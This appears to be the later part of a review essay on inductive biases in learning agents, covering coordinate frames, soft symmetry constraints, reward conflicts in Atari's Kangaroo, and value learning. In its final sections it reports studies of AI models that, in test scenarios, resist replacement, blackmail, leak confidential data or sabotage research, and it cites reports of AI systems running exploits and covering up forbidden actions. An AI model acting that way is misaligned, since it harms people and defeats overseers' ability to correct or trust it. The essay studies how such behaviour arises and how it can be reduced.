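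| Positions measured from | Transformer (ORBiT) | Simple network |
|---|---|---|
| The player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| The target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| A fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| A distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| A corner (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The landmark didn't help because it never moves. Measuring from it changes every position in the same way at every step, so the agent has nearly the same problem as with absolute coordinates. A distractor is worse because it turns and changes speed at random. Each time it turns, everything else in the agent's input appears to swing around it. The agents could still have calculated the distance between player and target from the other numbers, but they did not learn to do so in 3 million steps of training.

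Relative coordinates can also remove information the agent needs about its own position. Suppose the agent in the corridor has to stop in cell 4, wherever the target is. If it knows only that the target is three cells to its right, it can't tell whether it is in cell 4 and should stop, or in cell 3 and should take another step. A robot would have the same problem if it had to return to an unmarked charging point, stay inside an invisible boundary, or follow a rule that holds in only one room. Derstroff and colleagues expect the advantage of relative coordinates to shrink "wherever the world frame is itself the task structure".

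In Tag, ORBiT didn't need fixed landmarks to make up for the loss of absolute positions, even though the arena has walls. It still made 21.9 catches when the researchers removed both landmarks after training. It is less clear why relative coordinates lowered the transformer's score in Pong. The researchers suspect that the game is harder without absolute positions, but the simple network scored 18 with either kind of coordinates, so the missing information can't be the whole explanation.

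A related weakness of convolutional networks is that they have difficulty outputting a ball's position, because they process the ball the same way everywhere on the screen. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (Finzi, Benton and Wilson, 2021) describes earlier research that found this problem and solved it by adding a grid of coordinates to the input.

### Who chooses the assumption?

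Every way of choosing an agent's assumptions can go wrong. To give simulated robots a mirror symmetry, Finzi and colleagues had to label every number in each robot's state with its type, such as velocity or joint angle, and the body part it belonged to. They call this process error-prone.

An expert can also delete a concept that matters later. The Pong agent did well after Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from its list of objects. But an agent that doesn't know where the opponent is can't learn to aim away from it, which might matter against a better opponent. Scores on the original game would not reveal this problem, just as the agents' scores in River Raid did not show that they needed to see the river.

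A language model that proposes assumptions has to work from the evidence it receives. The robot that Jiang and colleagues trained to put a nut on a peg acquired its shortcut this way, and a human designer with the same five demonstrations might have made the same mistake.

A false regularity can also be hard to tell from a useful one. In a drawer-opening task, the same system designed a policy around a pattern in the demonstrations: the robot's horizontal movements were about four times the distance between its hand and the handle. The network then had to learn only the remaining difference, and success rose from 75% to 100%. The factor of four may come from how the demonstrations were produced, not from anything about drawers. If so, the assumption would fail with a demonstrator who moved differently, but it worked in every test the researchers ran.

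An agent that learns from people can copy their mistakes. An agent trained to imitate the 30 people in the princess game would learn only from recordings of direct walks to the princess, none of which would contain a hidden reward. More recordings of the same kind would not help. The effect was milder in the tile-board experiments, where training on people's descriptions made agents worse on the boards that people find hard.

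The designer's choice of which people to copy also matters. Dubey and colleagues connect their result to research in which instruction made learners explore less, and to a study in which children learned some kinds of causal relationship better than adults. The children seem to have been more open-minded about what the relationship might be. An agent that copied adults' assumptions would learn faster in familiar kinds of games, but it might also search more narrowly, as adults do.

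### Leaving a way around the bias

A designer who isn't sure of an assumption can make it soft. In the method that Finzi and colleagues propose, each layer of the network adds together the outputs of two paths. One path, $A$, has to obey the symmetry, and the other, $B$, is free to break it. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights in each path:

$$\frac{\lVert A \rVert^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\lVert B \rVert^2}{2\sigma_b^2}, \qquad \sigma_a > \sigma_b$$

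In the main experiments, $\sigma_a^2$ was 100,000 and $\sigma_b^2$ was 1, so a weight in the free path was penalized 100,000 times more than a weight of the same size in the symmetric path. The network therefore uses the symmetric path to fit as much as that path can, and the free path to fit the rest.

In tests on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum, the two-path network predicted the motion as well as a strictly symmetric one when the symmetry was exact. When wind disturbed the pendulum, the two-path network did better than both the strict network and an ordinary one. When the built-in symmetry was deliberately wrong, the strict network failed and the two-path network did as well as the ordinary one.

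The protection was less complete in a test where the built-in assumption was convolution. On photographs, where convolution helps, the strict network misclassified 12.0% of pictures, the two-path network 12.6% and the ordinary network 37.6%. On a table of energy data arranged like a picture, although neighbouring numbers had no special connection, the errors were 1.34 for the strict network, 0.73 for the two-path network and 0.39 for the ordinary one. These figures varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that even a soft version of a wrong bias can increase errors.

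With simulated walking and swimming robots, the soft symmetry usually sped up reinforcement learning, but it made training unstable for the humanoid, the most complex robot. The learning curves may also look better than they should. Chang and colleagues got different results when they reran the code, and they attribute the difference to the original plots showing the best performance so far at each point instead of the average.

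Their own method drops the bias only where it fails. The agent learns two models that predict what will happen next, only one of which must obey the symmetry. Where their predictions are unusually far apart, the agent switches to a policy and value estimates that ignore the symmetry. On the grid, this agent behaved like the strictly symmetric one when there were no obstacles and kept performing well as the researchers added them. On a task with a realistic robot arm, the strict agent became unstable, while the switching agent got the best results.

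An agent with the switch takes longer to train, and on a swimming robot whose symmetry is nearly exact, it ended with a lower score than the strict agent. Where something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, the agent with the switch mostly ignores the symmetry and gains little over ordinary reinforcement learning. The two models learn only from what the agent has experienced, so they can't reliably detect a broken symmetry in a place it never visits.

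A designer could add a similar unrestricted path around a concept bottleneck. The agent would rely mostly on the named concepts, and a small, penalised path would carry information straight from the picture. Finzi and colleagues say their method works for any restriction on a network's structure, but they did not test it on concept bottlenecks. The closest evidence is the success of the Atari agents that received object masks as well as raw pixels.

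A free path around a concept bottleneck could bring back the problem that the bottleneck was meant to solve. If an expert deletes the opponent from the list of concepts in Pong, the agent can use the free path to find it again in the pixels. A path that lets the agent use a river the designer forgot to list also lets it use a shortcut, and a person can no longer read the whole reason for a decision from the concepts. The designer would at least have to measure how much each decision depends on the free path.

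### Testing the bias on changed tasks

Another safeguard is to try several assumptions and keep the one that works best on variations the agent did not train on. This worked well for the robots Jiang and colleagues studied, and letting the language model revise its assumptions afterwards rarely reduced success. Across 24 combinations of task and number of demonstrations, the revision raised final success in 10, made no difference in 13 and lowered it in 1, where success at opening a door fell from 100% to 96.25%.

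Checking the policies seems to have helped mainly in situations like the ones the check covered. For their longer tasks, the researchers checked each policy only from starting points that appeared in the demonstrations. They compared the full system with one that skipped the check and had three policies for each skill instead of four. With moved objects, the full system succeeded 50% of the time and the unchecked one 52.5%. When the robot had to resume a half-finished task or stop early, which kept it closer to the demonstrated situations, the rates were 92.5% and 67.5%.

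*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes a simulated world in which a test can completely miss a false assumption of symmetry. The world behaves the same whichever way someone turns it, except for an effect along one fixed axis. Turning the scene around that axis doesn't change the effect, so even a strictly symmetric model could fit perfectly on a test that used only those turns. Only turns around other axes reveal that the symmetry is false.

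An agent that faces many short tasks can also learn a better prior from the earlier ones. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated tasks in which an agent chose ten times among six options. The rewards of the first three options tended to rise and fall together, and so did those of the last three. An agent that estimated only the average reward of each option soon did better than one with a fixed, wrong prior. An agent that also learned the correlations did better still, and after 5,000 tasks spent exploring, it did nearly as well as one that knew the true prior from the start.

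Correcting the prior takes a lot of experience. In the cases analysed, the number of tasks that guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ in the prior grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, so guaranteeing half the error takes four times as many tasks. The correction also works only if later tasks resemble the earlier ones.

### Letting the bias weaken with data

Ideally, a bias would guide the agent while it has little experience and matter less later. Bayesian learning does this automatically, because the evidence accumulates while the prior stays the same. Suppose a network can reduce its error by 0.01 per example by breaking a symmetry, but the prior adds a fixed penalty of 5 for doing so. With 100 examples, breaking the symmetry reduces the total error by only 1, so the network keeps it. With 1,000 examples, the reduction is 10, which exceeds the penalty, so the network breaks the symmetry.

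Some ways of writing the penalty prevent this. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* describes a two-path model that minimises its average squared error plus $\beta$ times the average squared output of the free path. Let $r$ be the part of the correct answer that the symmetric path can't produce, and $f$ the output of the free path. Training then minimises

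$$(r - f)^2 + \beta f^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \frac{r}{1 + \beta}$$

The free path corrects only half of the symmetric path's mistake when $\beta$ is 1, and 91% of it when $\beta$ is 0.1. More data doesn't change these fractions, because both terms are averages. To make the bias fade, the designer would have to lower $\beta$ as data come in.

Finzi and colleagues found some direct evidence that data can pull a network away from a wrong bias. They trained ten two-path networks on data with an exact symmetry and ten on data that only partly obeyed it. The second group learned solutions that broke the symmetry substantially more. However, they trained the networks with repeated passes over fixed datasets and did not test whether larger datasets would weaken the bias further.

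A bias that fades also stops protecting the agent from shortcuts. If a shortcut earns slightly more reward than the intended rule, it affects training in the same way as evidence that an assumed symmetry is false. The designer has to work out which of the two is present, for example with a test like the frozen opponent in Pong.

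## Does sharing human biases make an agent do what people want?

An agent can share people's assumptions about objects and causes and still do something they didn't intend. A policy can fit the task structure, earn the most reward under the designer's written rules, or do what the designer intended. These goals conflict in the Atari game Kangaroo but hardly at all in Pong, where hitting the ball past the opponent wins points and is also what people want the agent to do.

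### Punching monkeys or rescuing the joey

The player controls a mother kangaroo who starts at the bottom of the screen. Monkeys hold her joey captive on the top floor, and they punch her and throw coconuts as she tries to reach it. The game gives points for punching monkeys and collecting fruit as well as for reaching the joey. According to Delfosse and colleagues, an agent can earn more by punching monkeys than by climbing to the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch.

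SCoBots, the agents that receive a list of objects, did this too. Without human guidance they averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference player's 3,035, but did not complete the level. They had the exact positions of everything on the screen, so poor perception can't explain the failure. The researchers then added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided agents completed the level. The researchers had also removed every action that combines a punch with a movement, so the reward may not be the only reason the agents succeeded.

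The printed code for this reward doesn't use the joey's position. It works out which floor the player is on and rewards movement to the right on the lowest floor, to the left on the next, and so on. Moving ten pixels in the correct direction earns 10, and climbing ten pixels earns 2. The designer has therefore specified the route, and an agent could follow it without treating the joey as the goal. Moving the joey or the ladders after training, much as the coin was moved in CoinRun, would show whether the agent had learned the route or the goal.

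The scores also weaken the claim that the unguided agents were simply maximising reward. The guided agents averaged 4,050 points, so the unguided ones had missed a policy that scored higher and that people preferred. Far higher scores were possible, since a pixel-based agent reached about 13,300 in an older version of the test environment.

A person who sees a mother and a captive joey in Kangaroo will probably guess that the game is about a rescue. The same kind of guess led Dubey's players to earn less reward in the princess game, but in Kangaroo it would lead players to do what the designers intended. Whether the bias counts as a mistake therefore depends on whether one measures the reward or how well the player does what the designers intended.

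### What a better representation can repair

In the corridor, the two rules earned equal reward, so a bias could determine which one the agent learned. If punching earns more than rescuing, a bias towards rescuing has to outweigh the reward. A clearer view of the objects doesn't provide such a bias, and may even help an agent punch more accurately.

As in Pong, a readable decision tree helped Delfosse and colleagues notice and correct the problem, but a person still had to decide that the joey mattered more than the points.

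HackAtari, by Blüml and colleagues, includes a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts. This version should be easier for an agent that had learned to rescue the joey, but an agent that had learned only to punch would have nothing to hit. As with Seaquest without its enemies, a low score might only reflect what the original reward encouraged, so interpreting it requires examining the reward as well as the agent.

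### Learning what people approve of

There is a more direct argument that human-like representations help with values. Suppose a household robot steals some candy and its owner objects. If the robot groups actions as people do, it should also become less likely to steal money. If it groups them differently, it may have to try many harmful actions before it learns to avoid them.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Steal a quarter from the store keeper". They asked 200 people to rate the actions from 0 to 100 on qualities such as morality, honesty and fairness, and another 200 to rate how similar pairs of actions were. They then collected similarity ratings for the same pairs from 20 language models. A model's representational alignment is the correlation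 between its similarity ratings and people's. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the most human-like model's ratings differed a good deal from people's.

A simple learning agent used one model's similarities at a time. At each of 1,000 steps, it chose from ten actions, and its reward was the average human rating of the chosen action plus a little noise. It could try only 25 of the 50 actions during training. Afterwards, it chose among the other 25 without further learning.

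The agent predicts the rating of an untried action from the ratings of similar ones:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ contains the similarities among the tried actions, and $K_*$ contains their similarities to the new one. With a single tried action, whose similarity to itself is 1, the prediction is the similarity times the rating, with ratings measured from the midpoint of 50. Suppose stealing candy is rated 20, which is 30 below the midpoint. An agent that gives stealing a coin a similarity of 0.9 predicts a rating 27 below the midpoint, or 23. An agent that gives it a similarity of 0.1 predicts 47, so it may well try stealing the coin.

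The results mostly supported the argument. For nine of the ten qualities, agents with more human-like similarities earned more reward on the new actions, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. The exception was difficulty, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. During learning, however, the more human-like agents chose more actions rated below 50 for four qualities, including morality. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these actions were rated just below 50, and that the same agents chose far fewer of the worst actions.

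Models with human-like similarities might simply be better language models. To check this, the researchers gradually mixed people's similarities into each model's, and performance improved for every model, which makes it more likely that the similarities themselves helped. However, people may call two thefts similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the human similarities already contained some of the moral judgements the agent was supposed to learn.

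In another check, the researchers rewarded agents for the length of an action's description, which has nothing to do with values. An agent that used similarity in length learned this reward faster than one that used human similarities. When the reward was for morality instead, the length-based agent chose bad actions 594 times in 1,000 steps, compared with 38 for the agent with human similarities. Human-like representations therefore help agents learn human ratings, but not every possible reward.

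The effect was much weaker when nine large language models chose the actions themselves. The correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1, though statistically significant. The models' developers had already trained them to follow human preferences, and most of the models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, which left little room for improvement.

### The same similarities can teach the opposite values

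In this experiment, the reward was people's own judgement of each action, whereas an agent in Kangaroo gets points that conflict with what people want. The experiment therefore shows that human-like similarities help an agent learn from correct feedback, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the feedback is wrong.

The prediction formula makes the limitation clear. If a malicious trainer reverses every rating around the midpoint, $y$ becomes $-y$, and

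$$K_*^{\top} K^{-1}(-y) = -K_*^{\top} K^{-1}y$$

The agent's predictions are reversed too, and are exactly as accurate as before. Similarities between actions help it generalise from the ratings, but the ratings determine which actions it prefers. An agent that knows stealing candy resembles stealing a coin may therefore avoid both or seek out both, depending on the ratings.

A single rating can also hide why someone approves of an action. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. It argues that human values form a hierarchy, and that reducing them to one scale loses much of this structure. For example, two people might both rate lying to a friend at 30, one because they object to lying in itself and the other only because lies damage friendships. They would disagree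 about a lie that saved the friendship, but an agent that had learned only their ratings could not predict which of them would approve.

Wynn and colleagues acknowledge that they averaged the ratings of English-speaking internet users in the United States, although values vary between cultures and individuals. A representation that fits the average may not help an agent learn what a particular person wants.

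### How much human-likeness is needed?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, found that making a representation more human-like does not always help a vision model. They compared 491 models with over 425,000 human judgements of how similar pictures were, and tested how well each model learned new categories from a few examples.

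Their theory treats teaching as a conversation about similarity. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a dog than to a chair?" If the student's view disagrees with the teacher's on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of such questions, each answer carries

$$1 + \varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With no disagreement, this is 1 bit. At 10% disagreement it is about 0.53 bits, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 50%, the answers carry no information. But at 90%, they again carry 0.53 bits, because a student who knows that most answers are the wrong way round can reverse them.

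This predicts a U-shaped curve, and the researchers found one. The most human-like models learned best from few examples, but the least human-like ones did better than those in the middle. The pattern also appeared on photographs that fool most vision models. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models identified 60% of these correctly, compared with 10% for the five in the middle and 31% for the five least human-like. When the researchers accounted for ordinary accuracy, the relationship was much weaker, with a correlation of at most 0.24 on such unusual pictures.

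The theory may not explain the left side of the curve. It applies to models that disagree with people more than half the time, which a model that merely organises pictures in its own way would not necessarily do. Some models with low alignment may learn well for other reasons. Either way, Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. They add that in fields such as protein folding, a model should match the laws of the system instead of human judgements.

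Learning categories from few examples is also different from learning values. A vision model with human-like representations can identify a weapon quickly without having any preference about how someone uses it.

### People share biases but disagree about values

The strongest reason to doubt that human biases lead to good behaviour is that people have these biases and still don't always behave well. Nearly everyone assumes that objects persist and that other people have goals, yet people disagree about politics, money and how to treat animals. A thief and a shopkeeper can agree about where the cash is, who owns it and what will happen if someone takes it, and still want different things.

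A learner that resembles people may also acquire their faults. Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that models aligned with human representations may reproduce or even amplify social biases in the data. A hiring program could learn to group applicants as its human teachers do, including by ethnicity, and then apply an unfair judgement about one applicant to the whole group. The same ability that helps the household robot generalise from candy to money would make this problem worse.

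A hopeful argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write, is that an agent with human-like biases in one task may also generalise in human-like ways in others. If so, people could predict the agent more easily, and its mistakes would be more familiar. This is plausible for objects and categories, but an agent can still behave badly in predictable ways. People who find the argument attractive also accept that designers should not copy every human bias.

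In the forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but is seriously concerned about future ones. evhub sees a close call between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would want after ideal reflection, and would probably choose Claude. This is one researcher's judgement, not a measurement, but evhub treats a typical person as a modest standard and separates being human-like from having good values.

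### What language models learn from good examples

Alignment training for language models raises the same problem as the corridor. A set of good answers may fit several rules, such as "be honest" and "refuse when the situation looks like this test". Which rule the model learns depends partly on its existing inductive biases.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this with conversations about cheese. They wanted to train a model to prefer affordable things, but their examples contained only specific preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, which could also come from favouring American products. They first trained two copies of a small language model on different sets of documents, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by support for America. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

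The first model went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents and conversations together, so the models were not just repeating the documents. Of the language-model experiments here, this one comes closest to isolating an inductive bias, because the two models generalised differently from the same final data. It also shows that the method can instil either value.

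Li and colleagues then tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. The model can try to prevent this through harmful acts, such as leaking confidential information. Training on documents about the intended values, followed by ordinary conversations that demonstrated them, cut harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%. With much more data, however, this simpler method worked as well on the second model.

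In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
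| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these reasoned answers | 85 million | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows show the same good behaviour, but the answers in the third also explain it. The explanation makes a narrow rule such as "don't do this in this kind of story" less likely to fit. In the last row, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so these examples look much less like the test. The model trained on them also did best on a broader set of alignment tests. Its good behaviour depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

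Training a model directly on situations like the test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Similarly, an agent can play one version of Pong perfectly but lose when the opponent freezes.

### A harmful bias learned from people

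Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mainly from what the model had learned before its alignment training. That training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, whereas the test required the model to act on its own. They suggest that the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and relied on its expectations of how an AI behaves in such stories. Many of those expectations probably came from science fiction.

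Two results support this explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training it on new stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, even though the stories did not describe the test situations. In a larger experiment, training on such stories and on documents about Claude's intended values cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers are not sure which features of the stories matter.

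If the explanation is right, the model learned a harmful bias from stories that people had written for entertainment, not as instructions for AI, and used them to fill a gap in its training. Absorbing human assumptions from text may therefore not be enough to give a model good values. The remedy also drew on human ideas, because Anthropic decided which values the new documents and stories should show.

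Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about newer models. Lindsey wrote seven months after Kutasov and colleagues, and says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training transferred well but tested a limited set of situations, mostly on older and smaller models, and did not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a badly designed reward.

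These studies show that a model's prior assumptions, which are inductive biases in a general sense, affect which values it learns from its training examples. They do not test the biases that help people learn games, since none compared models with different assumptions about objects, causes or similarity. The researchers changed the models' assumptions by adding text that stated or illustrated the intended values, which is much more specific help than a preference for objects over pixels.

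The tile-game method of Kumar and colleagues could connect the two questions. Researchers could train agents, only some of which also learn to predict people's descriptions, in games where the reward fits both the goal most people would name and an accidental one. After training, they could separate the two goals to test whether the more human-like agents chose the intended one more often. They could then gradually raise the reward for the accidental goal, until the game resembled Kangaroo, and measure how much extra reward it takes to overcome the human bias.
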